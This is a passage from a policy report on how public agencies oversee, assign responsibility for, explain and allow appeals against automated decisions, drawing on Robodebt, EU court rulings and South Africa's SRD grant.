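The most convincing explanation is that the social workers and the algorithm used different information. The workers had heard the new allegation and knew the algorithm did not use it, so they had a good reason to depart from a score that seemed too low for the allegation. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a recruiter who rejected the AI's advice was working from the same information as the AI.

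The form of the advice may also have helped. The Colorado score described a family's risk without telling the team what to do, so it was closer to a flag than to the drug recommendations that failed to help clinicians in Jacobs and colleagues' study. But the score seems to have been useful, whereas people in Adam and colleagues' crisis-line experiment took little notice of the flags.

Team discussion is another plausible reason. A worker who has to persuade four colleagues may find it harder to accept or reject a score without thinking. But every team in the trial discussed its cases, so Grimon and Mills could not compare teams with individuals. Some gains in equality were greater in larger teams, but harm did not clearly fall further. The county also had not assigned team sizes at random.

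The tool could also have worked by reminding teams to consider the family's history. In 11 per cent of the cases assigned to the tool, workers tried to see the score but could not because of a temporary fault. Those children did about as well as the control group, which suggests that trying to look up the score was not enough. Any number on the screen might still have prompted the same discussion.

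Finally, the trial compared children's later health under two ways of working, whereas most of the other experiments checked decisions against an answer chosen by experts or already known to the researchers. It was also a single trial in one mostly white and fairly prosperous county, and its main result was only just below the usual limit for statistical significance. Another agency could copy the county's method with more confidence than it could expect the same 21 per cent result. It could withhold the score for a random half of families during the first year and compare what happens to the two groups.

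### Limits that trigger suspension

One successful test does not show that a review will keep working, because staff, caseloads and software change. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for continuous and rigorous assessment of whether human control is effective. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring that includes comparison with pre-defined performance thresholds, and they list halting a process as a possible intervention. Walter concludes that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm or makes the harm worse.

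The governing body should set the limits before it sees any results. Once a system is in daily use, managers can nearly always find a reason to discount a bad result, such as new staff or an unusually hard test. Researchers guard against this by registering their predictions. Gaudeul and colleagues had predicted in advance that professionals would follow the fair AI more often, so they had to report that they were wrong.

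For the invented benefits office, the limits might look like this.

| What the office measures | Limit | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that reviewers catch | 30 or fewer of 50 | A new test within two weeks, then suspension if the result is no better |
| Overrides that a second caseworker confirms | Half or fewer in a quarterly sample | Suspension until the office finds the cause |
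| The system's errors in a random sample | More than 15 per cent | Suspension |
| Wrongly stopped payments among disabled claimants | More than twice the rate for others | Suspension for all claimants |
| Serious harm | One family loses its home after the office wrongly stops a payment | Suspension the same day |

A pass mark on a small test will sometimes give the wrong result. Reviewers who catch 70 per cent of errors on average still have about an 8 per cent chance of failing by catching 30 or fewer out of 50. Those who catch only half have about a 6 per cent chance of passing. Requiring a second failure before suspension reduces the risk of stopping a good arrangement to less than 1 per cent, but it also leaves claimants exposed to a bad one for two more weeks. The office can reduce that danger by continuing all payments until the second result arrives. If a family loses its home because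 of the arrangement, the office should suspend it without waiting for a second case.

When the system is suspended, its outputs stop affecting claimants, so the office needs enough trained caseworkers to decide urgent claims without it and a rule that payments continue while other claims wait. If managers believe the system is accurate enough to run without the human review that failed, they must ask the governing body to approve that, because its original approval was for a system with a working human check. They would also have to comply with the legal limits on solely automated decisions.

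The office should restart the system only after it has changed something that could explain the failure, such as the caseload or the screen, and reviewers have passed a new test of the same difficulty. If the office lowers the pass mark instead, the governing body should treat this as a new decision about how many wrongly stopped payments it is willing to accept.

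## Assigning responsibility before something goes wrong

When an office suspends its system after someone loses her home, it still has to work out who is responsible, and by then everyone involved has a reason to blame someone else. Suppose a benefits office's only reviewer must confirm 120 flagged claims a day, which leaves three minutes for each. The system flags a claim from Rosa, a cleaner, because nobody has scanned a letter from her employer, but the reviewer sees only a score. The reviewer confirms the flag, Rosa's payment stops, and a few months later she loses her flat.

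### Blame for the nearest person

The reviewer's name is on the decision, so she is the obvious person to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people in her position take the blame for an automated system's failure although they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

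One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no gauge that directly showed the level of cooling water, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident, and had kept the reactor running.

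In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Video from inside the car showed the safety driver looking down just before the crash. Television stations played it repeatedly, and coverage soon focused on the driver. She may well have been partly at fault, but there was no similar footage of Uber's decision to disable the safety features.

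Elish is describing more than ordinary scapegoating, because the rules can make the operator the only part of the system that can fail. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If a plane then crashes because of miscommunication between the pilot and the autopilot, the autopilot has met its standard and only the pilot can be blamed. A provider could put Rosa's reviewer in the same position with a contract clause that requires a human to check every flag.

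Operators do not always take the blame for an accident. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, to give patients massive overdoses. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects crumple zones, where operators are blamed for failures they had little control over, mainly just after a highly publicised accident. This is a good reason not to assign blame in the first press release.

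### When nobody answers

Suppose an inquiry clears Rosa's reviewer because she had too little time and couldn't see that a letter was missing. The reviewer's manager says he based the caseload on the provider's estimate. The provider points to the human check in its contract, and the governing body says it approved the system because of that check. If the inquiry accepts all these excuses, there is a *responsibility gap*, meaning that nobody answers for what happened to Rosa.

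The office gave the reviewer a duty she could not fulfil, and everyone else relied on her to fulfil it. If the inquiry stops at her, she becomes a crumple zone, but if it goes further, it may find a responsibility gap.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that people can't fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does if they can't predict or control it. Society must then either give up these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that no one can fairly be held responsible for what they do. His argument is less convincing for a benefits office, because someone there chose to let an unpredictable machine stop people's payments and can be held responsible for that choice.

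Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that bureaucracies and companies can create responsibility gaps even without machine learning, because many people each contribute a little to the harm. They distinguish four gaps. In Rosa's case, there is a *culpability* gap if everyone has a legitimate excuse. There is a *moral accountability* gap if the reviewer can't explain her own decision because she doesn't understand the score. There is a *public accountability* gap if the office can't explain the decision to citizens, perhaps because analysts at a private firm made the important choices. There is an *active responsibility* gap if the people who design and use the system don't know they have a duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to act on it. The office can do most about this last gap in advance, by telling each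 person what she has to prevent and giving her the means to do so.

### Whether overseers feel responsible

Naming someone as responsible may have little effect if that person doesn't feel responsible. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how restricting people's choices affects that feeling. They analysed answers from 274 people recruited online, who each watched ten 40-second videos of a delivery drone. In every video the drone got into trouble, for example because of bad weather, and the participant had seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could choose from all six actions, four, two or only one.

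In the first nine videos, one of the available actions always saved the drone. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone".

People with only one available action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from one another. The one-action group also felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash. They made the best decisions in the first nine videos, but this was almost guaranteed because the only action they could select was the right one. Reducing the options from six to four or two did not significantly improve decisions.

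Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. But in the tenth video, nobody in any group could have saved the drone, yet people who had several useless actions to choose from felt more responsible than people who had one. The appearance of a choice may have been enough to make them feel responsible. If so, a reviewer whose manager reverses all her overrides might still blame herself for decisions she could not change. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer such pseudo-choices.

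The participants were not trained overseers, and no real drone was at risk. They judged themselves, the AI and its developer, but not the employer, and outsiders were not asked whom they would blame, so the experiment doesn't test Elish's claim directly. The results on the AI's responsibility are unclear, because the abstract reports no difference between the groups, while the results section reports one between the one-action and six-action groups. A companion paper on the same experiment, *Give Me a Choice* by Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024), reports that people with one action found the work less meaningful, increasingly so as the task went on.

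### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme automated a fixed calculation that anyone could have checked by hand, and it did not use machine learning. It is still relevant because its worst failures concerned who approved the rule, who heard the warnings and who could stop it. An office that uses a machine-learning model has to settle the same questions, and the model's calculations are harder to check.

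The Department of Human Services developed the scheme to recover supposed overpayments going back to 2010–11, and began piloting it in 2015. Entitlement depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures often covered a whole year. The department relied heavily on *income averaging*, which spreads earnings evenly over the period. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits, although she reported her income correctly. The method is accurate for people with steady pay, but many people claim benefits because their pay has changed.

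The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that the scheme's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. It also found no meaningful human intervention in calculating and notifying debts during the online phase, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). The department therefore issued debts based on wrong data without anyone reviewing them.

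Robodebt needed more than a human in the loop, which a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* took to be the main lesson. An officer who checked every notice carefully but applied averaging as instructed would still have issued unlawful debts. To avoid this, she would have needed the authority to ask for payslips or to refuse to use the method.

In November 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers told the Department of Social Services that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to the separate Department of Human Services at the time, LSJ reports. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). A tribunal also rejected averaging in many cases, according to Community Legal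 Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Those rulings helped the people who had appealed, but they did not stop the Department of Human Services from sending the same kind of notice to others.

Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the government used robodebt to raise $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government collected more than $750 million from 381,000 people and reached a $1.2 billion settlement with victims in 2020. Mothers told the royal commission about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair* (2026) reports that the government's benefits agency took $11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account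 without warning in 2017.

In a sealed section of its report, the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC at first declined to investigate. It said that the Royal Commission had fully explored their conduct and that the NACC could not impose sanctions, according to Curtis, in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*. The NACC then opened an investigation in April 2025 and published its findings in March 2026.

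The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two senior officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct. The commission found that in 2015 Mark Withnell of Human Services intentionally misled officers at Social Services while the proposal for a Cabinet committee was being prepared. It also found that in 2017 Serena Wilson of Social Services intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme. The commission cleared the other four people of corruption, including Scott Morrison, who initiated the scheme as social services minister and later became prime minister. It referred nobody to prosecutors, because key admissions were not admissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

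These findings concern dishonesty, so they don't settle who should answer for the averaging and the harm it caused. In its response to the Royal Commission, the Australian Government said that ministers of the previous government bore "ultimate responsibility". Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed the finding that he was not corrupt and said it cleared him of misleading Cabinet. According to SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, the anti-corruption commission blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to realise that their advice was misleading. Both positions can hold, because an honest minister can still be answerable to Parliament for a scheme he started. But by the time the Royal Commission was set up in 2022, those ministers had left government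 and could no longer lose their posts.

Officials can also avoid consequences by leaving their jobs. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the law make clear that the Public Service Commissioner can investigate former heads of agencies. It also recommended that departments have a system for bringing important tribunal rulings to senior officials' attention. The government accepted the Commission's recommendations, at least in principle. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

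### Who answers for one decision

Rosa's office can agree on who answers for what before it switches the system on. In the table, each duty has one owner, someone outside that role who can question the owner, and a possible consequence, as Bovens' account of accountability requires. The last column lists the power the owner must have for the duty to be fair.

| Duty | Who answers | To whom | Possible consequence | Power needed |
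|---|---|---|---|---|
| The aim of the system | The minister | Parliament | Loss of office, or a vote to end the scheme | To refuse the system or end it |
| The threshold | The head of the office | The governing body | An order to change it | To move the threshold or pay for more reviewers |
| The model's performance | The office's chief analyst | An outside auditor | A published finding and withdrawal of the model | To see the provider's test data and take the model out of use |
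| The reviewer's time and information | Her manager | The head of the office | A smaller caseload, or discipline if he ignored complaints | To cut the caseload and have the screen changed |
| The decision about Rosa | The reviewer | A senior caseworker | Back payment for Rosa, and discipline only if the reviewer had a fair chance to get it right | To reject the flag, or keep paying Rosa while she asks for evidence |
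| Acting on warnings | A senior official who did not choose the system | The ombudsman | Public criticism, or dismissal after a serious failure | To suspend the system the same day |

If the owner of a duty lacks the power listed in the last column, the office should grant it or give the duty to someone who has it. For example, a reviewer with three minutes per claim can't find out why a letter is missing. If she isn't allowed to continue the payment while she asks about it, her manager has to answer for the mistake. She also needs knowledge, attention and motivation, which a table of duties can't supply.

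The provider is not in the table because it answers to the office under its contract. The office can demand money back from the provider for misleading accuracy figures, but the office itself should still answer to Rosa, because she did not choose the provider and has no contract with it.

A specific official needs to be responsible for warnings, because they often reach people who can't act on them. In Australia, a lawyer, a tribunal member and a claimant could each see that averaging was wrong, but none of them could stop it. In Rosa's office, if three earlier claimants had complained about unscanned letters, this official would have to record the complaints, investigate and reply in writing within, say, ten working days. If the official decided to do nothing, she would have to give her reasons, so she could not later claim that nobody had told her.

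A table of duties can also encourage people to ignore everything outside their own row. The office can reduce this risk by requiring all staff to report dangers to the official in charge of warnings. It also needs a rule that the governing body is responsible for anything the table leaves out. Otherwise, there could be nobody responsible for the first unforeseen problem, such as a fault in the scanning contractor's equipment.

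### What to record at the time

Nobody can answer properly for a decision if the evidence behind it has disappeared. Six months later, the provider may have updated the model and a clerk may have scanned the missing letter, so Rosa's file would show a different score and more documents than the reviewer saw. The record should preserve what the reviewer saw at the time.

| Item | Entry for Rosa | What it helps to establish |
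|---|---|---|
| Model version and threshold | Version 3.2, threshold 75 | Whether others flagged by the same version need a check |
| Data used | Earnings to March, no employer's letter | Whether the fault lay in the data or the model |
| Output shown | "81, likely overpayment", no reason or warning | What the reviewer could have known |
| Reviewer's decision and reason | Confirmed: "No proof of reduced hours" | Whether she considered the case or only the score |
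| Time and documents opened | 2 minutes 50 seconds, summary page only | Whether the caseload allowed a proper check |

The reviewer should write down her reason when she decides, because an explanation she reconstructs after a complaint may be wrong even if it is honest.

As with the video of the Uber driver, investigators may blame the reviewer because a log like this shows what she did to the second, but includes nothing about the meeting at which someone set her caseload. The office should therefore keep equally careful records of who approved the threshold, what evidence they had, who set the caseload and what warnings arrived. The Royal Commission made similar recommendations for departments, including standards for documenting important decisions and discussions. It also recommended that within three months of receiving draft legal advice, officials should either have it finalised or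 record why they did not, which would make it much harder to ignore unwelcome advice by leaving it in draft.

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is far too short for benefits decisions, since Robodebt pursued supposed overpayments from years earlier. An office should keep the records for as long as it can reclaim the money or the claimant can challenge the decision.

### Oversight as reassurance

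Until Rosa lost her flat, her office could truthfully have told the public that a person confirmed every decision. Wilson and colleagues call such claims "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They object that "human in the loop" makes a system sound safe without describing what the human does. They advise asking what effect the human has and whether anyone has evidence of it. If the human has no evident effect, they think the claim is probably humanwashing. Rosa's office could not have answered these questions because it had never tested its reviewer.

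The charge is true of many public statements, but it doesn't show that the office wanted to deceive anyone, because managers may sincerely believe in a check they have never tested. It also doesn't follow that the office should remove the reviewer. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, agrees that oversight policies often fail to prevent harm or to make accountability more stable, but argues that good oversight depends on relationships between the reviewer and her colleagues, the system's developers and the people affected. If Banks is right, Rosa's reviewer needed a colleague to consult and a way to reach the developers, as well as more time.

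Defenders of naming a responsible person can also reply that it gives people someone to complain to. AIhub argues that automating people out of Robodebt effectively denied those affected any recourse or understanding of the decision. A reviewer who misses errors can still help fix them afterwards. If Rosa can phone someone who can find the letter and restart her payment, she may lose a week's money instead of her flat.

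This is a good argument for having someone to deal with complaints, but it doesn't show that the check before the decision works. Different people could do the two jobs. A named contact who can't open the file or change the result only gives Rosa someone to be angry with, and becomes another crumple zone. The office could test whether its contact is effective by counting how many complaints lead to a correction and how long each correction takes.

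A benefits agency could make its public statement about human oversight more specific. Instead of saying "a person confirms every decision", it could say that a caseworker has about three minutes to check each flagged claim, and name an officer who can restart a payment the same day. If managers would be embarrassed to publish the review time, they should reduce the caseload before they launch the system.

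## Giving affected people reasons and a way to contest decisions

An officer who can restart a payment the same day can't help Rosa much if she doesn't know why her payment stopped or whom to phone. To contest a decision fully, a person has to learn that AI played a part in it, get a reason, correct any factual errors and challenge the decision. If the decision followed a bad rule, someone also has to challenge the rule. The table shows what can stop people at each step.

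| Step | Someone in a mental health crisis | A child | A claimant without savings | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning that AI was used | She has stopped opening letters | The school tells her parents, or nobody | He hears only the result | A plain notice, with a copy to an advocate she chose earlier |
| Getting a reason | She can't take in four pages | She needs an adult to ask | He has no phone credit | A one-page reason that arrives without a request |
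| Correcting a fact | The disputed fact is a clinician's opinion of her | Adults hold all her records | He can't take a day off to collect documents | Staff who fetch the records themselves |
| Challenging the decision | The deadline passes while she is in hospital | The school year ends before the hearing | He can't pay rent while he waits | Late appeals, temporary help and continued payment |
| Challenging the rule | She is too ill to lead a public case | She has no vote | He can't risk legal costs | A charity or ombudsman that can act for a whole group |

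These obstacles add up. If seven in ten people get past each step (an invented figure), only about one in six completes all five.

*Human Review of Automated Decision*, part of a report on technology in mental health care, argues that people should be able to get a human review of any automated decision that draws on data about their mental health. It adds that a review after the fact does not justify using the system. But a patient in crisis may be unable to request a review. A clinic could review such decisions without waiting for a request when a patient is in hospital, or let an advocate request a review for her if she agreed to this while well.

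### Two notices for one decision

Suppose Rosa's office had written to her before it stopped her payment. It might have sent this notice:

> An automated system helped us assess your claim. Your claim scored 81, above the threshold of 75. The factors that contributed most were your earnings history, the number of changes to your claim, the time since your last review and your type of work. Your payment will stop on 1 June. You may appeal within one month.

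Or it might have sent this one:

> We plan to stop your payment on 1 June because we think you still work 30 hours a week. We relied on the earnings your employer reported up to March. You told us your hours fell in April, but we can't find a letter or payslip that shows this. If you now work fewer than 20 hours, your payment should continue. You can send us either document, or phone Leila Shah, who can ask your employer and change this decision. We will keep paying you until she has considered your reply. A computer system picked your claim for a check, and a caseworker made the decision.

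Everything in the first notice may be true, but it gives Rosa nothing she could dispute. She can't show that her earnings history contributed less than the office thinks, and she would have to guess that her hours were the problem.

The second notice makes a claim about Rosa's life that could be false. It names the evidence, the rule that makes her hours relevant and the documents that would change the result. She would see at once that the office had lost her employer's letter. If she still worked 30 hours, she would know to dispute the 20-hour limit instead.

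The second notice is truthful only if the missing proof was the caseworker's actual reason. If he confirmed the flag because the score was 81 and then looked for a fact to put in the letter, Rosa could send the proof and find that the score still counted against her. This is another reason to have caseworkers record their reasons when they decide.

The second notice also doesn't explain why the system picked her. If the system keeps picking cleaners whose claims are correct, an advocate would need the information in the first notice and figures for other claimants to show this.

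### What the Court of Justice requires

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman known in court as CK a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good, which contradicted the refusal.

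In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the GDPR gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must show which of their personal data the system used. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The company can't use the system's complexity as an excuse. In a case like CK's, it may be enough to say to what extent different data would have changed the result.

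The Court reasoned that the right is meant to let people contest automated decisions, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for them. Rosa's first notice would probably fail this test, because it lists kinds of data without explaining how they led to the result.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to receive much more, including the formula, the value she got for each factor, and other people's scores from the six months before and after hers. She could have used these to check whether the explanation was true. The Court of Justice's version is easier to read but harder to verify, which matters when a company has already given an explanation that didn't fit the facts.

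The Court's ruling on trade secrets partly solved this problem, although CK may still not see everything. Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret allowed it to withhold further information. The Court held that a company that makes this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same applies if the explanation would reveal other people's data. The Court also found that an Austrian law that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

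The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, which can include a score that someone else relies on heavily, as in the SCHUFA case. Rosa's office could reply that a caseworker made the decision. The ruling also came too late to help CK much as a customer. An Austrian court had found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet owed her an explanation, and more than five years later her case still had to return to a court in Vienna.

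### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even when a human makes the final decision. Under Article 86, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, the affected person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must also affect her legally or in a similarly significant way, and she must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

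Article 86 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, which are in Chapter III, but the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does not postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also treats 2 August as the start date for every remaining provision that the Omnibus did not postpone.

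A deployer might still resist a request by arguing that no system counts as high-risk until 2 December 2027, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed to that date. The affected person could reply that Article 86 refers to systems listed in Annex III, and that the list already exists. A court would have to settle this. A benefits office with an older system might claim to have until August 2030, the compliance deadline that FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives for high-risk systems intended for public authorities.

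Article 86 also leaves out many patients. A suicide-risk score usually counts as high-risk through medical device law, not Annex III, so a patient whose clinic uses one may have no right to an explanation under this article. Someone who has the right still needs to know that the clinic, school or office used AI before she can ask for an explanation. The article doesn't require anyone to change the decision after explaining it.

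### Should fraud criteria stay secret?

Benefits agencies have a good reason to keep some criteria secret. If an agency revealed that its model flags claims with rent just below the legal limit, dishonest claimants would claim slightly less rent. Organised groups could submit test claims to find out what gets through. The model would then catch fewer fraudulent claims, and the agency might have to check more honest people to find the same amount of fraud. The DWP gives a similar reason for keeping some criteria of its Universal Credit model confidential.

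In CK's case, the Court suggested telling people what would have changed their result. That helps an honest borrower understand the result, but it would be risky here because it would help a fraudster avoid detection next time. The GDPR also lets national law restrict the right to an explanation if the restriction is proportionate and respects the essence of the right.

However, this argument supports secrecy about how the agency selects claims, which the agency can maintain while giving reasons for its decisions. Rosa's second notice gives the fact the office relied on but reveals nothing about the model. She could exploit this only by forging a letter, which the office can check with her employer. If a fact is too sensitive to reveal to the person who would lose her payment because of it, the agency should find other evidence or keep paying her.

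Explaining why a claimant was selected for review is harder, because the review may fail if the claimant knows in advance what the reviewer is looking for. An agency could explain the selection after it closes the review, at least in general terms. It could also show the full criteria and the error rates for each group to an independent auditor, much as the Court of Justice requires companies to show trade secrets to an authority. An auditor can judge whether a criterion is unfair on average, but won't know each claimant's circumstances, such as that a deposit paid for a funeral.

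### When an appeal repeats the same check

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays about eight million people R370 (about $23) a month. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) automatically checks applicants against their bank accounts and government databases. The checks seem to rely on fixed rules and data matching rather than machine learning, but applicants face the same problem of how to contest an automated finding.

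Some of the records were badly out of date or wrong. In 2020, SASSA rejected 3.3 million applications, 2.1 million of them because the applicant appeared in the unemployment insurance database. According to allAfrica's *20 Years of Sassa*, SASSA later said that up to 85 per cent of those 2.1 million rejections, or nearly 1.8 million, may have been wrong.

The bank checks could go wrong even when the records were accurate. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains that any deposit could count as income, including a loan or money that the applicant was holding for someone else. Elitsha News' *Monumental judgement widens access to SRD grant* describes a woman whose community had paid money into her account for her mother's funeral. Soon afterwards, SASSA refused her the grant without letting her explain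 the money. The deposits were real, so she had no factual error to correct and instead needed someone to hear what they were for.

An appeal could not provide this. From August 2021, people who appealed could not submit new evidence, a restriction the state conceded in the High Court of South Africa in *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development* (2025). From April 2022, the bank check prevailed if it conflicted with the other databases. Daily Maverick (2026) reports that the court found appeals repeated the same flawed checks. A second check that uses the same data and rules as the first will normally give the same answer, so a low success rate on appeal would be weak evidence that the refusals were right.

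In January 2025, the High Court declared several of the grant's regulations unconstitutional and invalid. They included the database checks, the requirement to apply online and the ban on new evidence, according to Fasken's *Breaking Barriers High Court Declares SRD Grant Rules Unconstitutional* (2025). Gaffley says the ruling also covered the automated bank checks, but he does not think automated decisions are inherently unlawful.

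The ruling is not final, as the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. The Department of Social Development has since told Parliament that it can't finalise its planned income support policy until the court decides, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports the government's claim that expanding the grant as the High Court ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year. That is a serious objection to the parts of the order that would raise the grant and the income limit, but a much weaker one to hearing new evidence, since an applicant who proves that she qualifies under the existing rules is asking only for money the state already owes her.

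### Who goes without money while the office checks

In 2025, the UK tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families after matching their claims with Home Office travel records. The records appeared to show that a parent had left the country and not come back. But many had returned, including people from Northern Ireland who had flown home through Dublin. HMRC apologised and said it would check tax records for signs of a job in Britain, and give families time to reply before stopping their payments.

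This case went wrong through data matching, without AI. A missing record of a return flight is weak evidence that a family has emigrated, but HMRC stopped the payments first and then required parents to prove that they still lived in the UK. If HMRC had asked first, a parent could have corrected the mistake without losing a payment.

Continuing to pay people while they appeal also costs money. Suppose 100 people appeal against losing £150 a week, appeals take six weeks and 60 people win. If the office keeps paying everyone, it gives £36,000 to the 40 people who lose, and may recover some of it. If it stops paying, the 60 people who win each go without £900 they were owed until their appeal is decided. Someone without savings may lose their flat before the money arrives.

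People who lose their appeals may then owe £900, and fear of this debt could deter others from appealing. The office can let claimants choose whether to keep receiving the money. It can also collect any debt in small amounts and write it off unless the claimant was dishonest.

### The errors that never reach an appeal

Suppose an office refuses 1,000 claims and 100 of the refusals are wrong. If 10 of those 100 claimants appeal and all 10 win, the office corrects their decisions, but the other 90 errors stay hidden. A manager who counted only successful appeals would put the error rate at 1 per cent instead of 10 per cent.

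Appeals can also give a false picture of who is harmed. Suppose 50 of the wrong refusals affect people in good health and 50 affect people with severe depression. If nine of the healthy people appeal but only one of those with depression does, the system will appear to make nine times as many mistakes about healthy people, although it made the same number about each group. Appeals reveal hardly any errors in people's favour, since few people appeal against money they should not have received.

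In school testing, as with Australia's disability support plans, the share of appeals that succeed is a poor guide to the error rate. Texas uses software to score most written answers in its state school tests. The Dallas school district reported that when it asked the state to rescore about 4,600 tests, more than four in ten came back with a higher score. Dallas had selected tests whose scores it doubted, so that share can't be applied to all Texas tests, but it was a good reason to look for similar answers elsewhere. Texas charges $50 for a rescore and waives the fee if the score rises, so a parent or a poor district has to risk money to find out whether a mark is wrong. The Dallas request could raise scores only for the pupils whose tests the district sent in.

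### From one appeal to a changed rule

When an appeal succeeds, the office should record what caused the mistake and look for other people it affected. Suppose four of the ten successful appeals in the example involved letters that arrived but were never scanned, like the one from Rosa's employer. The office searches the other 990 refusals for claims with a missing document and a letter in the post room. It finds 60, which a caseworker can check in 15 hours at 15 minutes each. If 36 of these refusals were wrong, the number of hidden errors falls from 90 to 54.

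The office should then pay those 36 people without waiting for them to appeal. It should also change the rule that let the mistake happen, for example by requiring staff to search the unscanned post before stopping a payment over a missing document. Australia's Robodebt scheme lacked this step, so tribunal rulings against income averaging did not end its use.

A search like this finds only errors with a known cause. To find others, the office can have caseworkers make fresh decisions on a random sample of the remaining refusals. A sample of 200 would contain about a dozen of the 54 undetected errors, and some of those may have causes that nobody has raised on appeal.

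Sometimes an office applies its rule correctly and the rule itself is the problem. Ji notes that research on recourse, which studies how people can reverse an algorithm's decision, usually takes the algorithm's target as given. For example, a South African applicant could have learned that she would qualify if less money entered her account. She could then have refused help from her family, but she would have had no way to question whether a gift should count as income.

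In April 2022, the South African government cut the grant's income limit from R595 to R350 a month, and only 5.2 million people qualified under the new rules. An applicant with R400 a month could not have won an appeal, because SASSA had applied the limit correctly. In June, the Black Sash, a civil society organisation, challenged the limit in court. The government settled and raised the limit to R624 in August, and by October the grant was reaching about 7.5 million people a month. Other changes may have contributed to the increase, but individual appeals could not have raised the limit.

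The later case over automated checks has taken much longer. The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, started it in July 2023 and brought it jointly with the campaign group #PayTheGrants. They acted in the public interest so that no single applicant had to bring the case. A deployer could offer a quicker route by letting any charity or group of affected people complain about a rule, and requiring the governing body to publish a reasoned answer within, say, two months. If the answer was poor, the complainants could still go to court, and they would have the governing body's reasons in writing.
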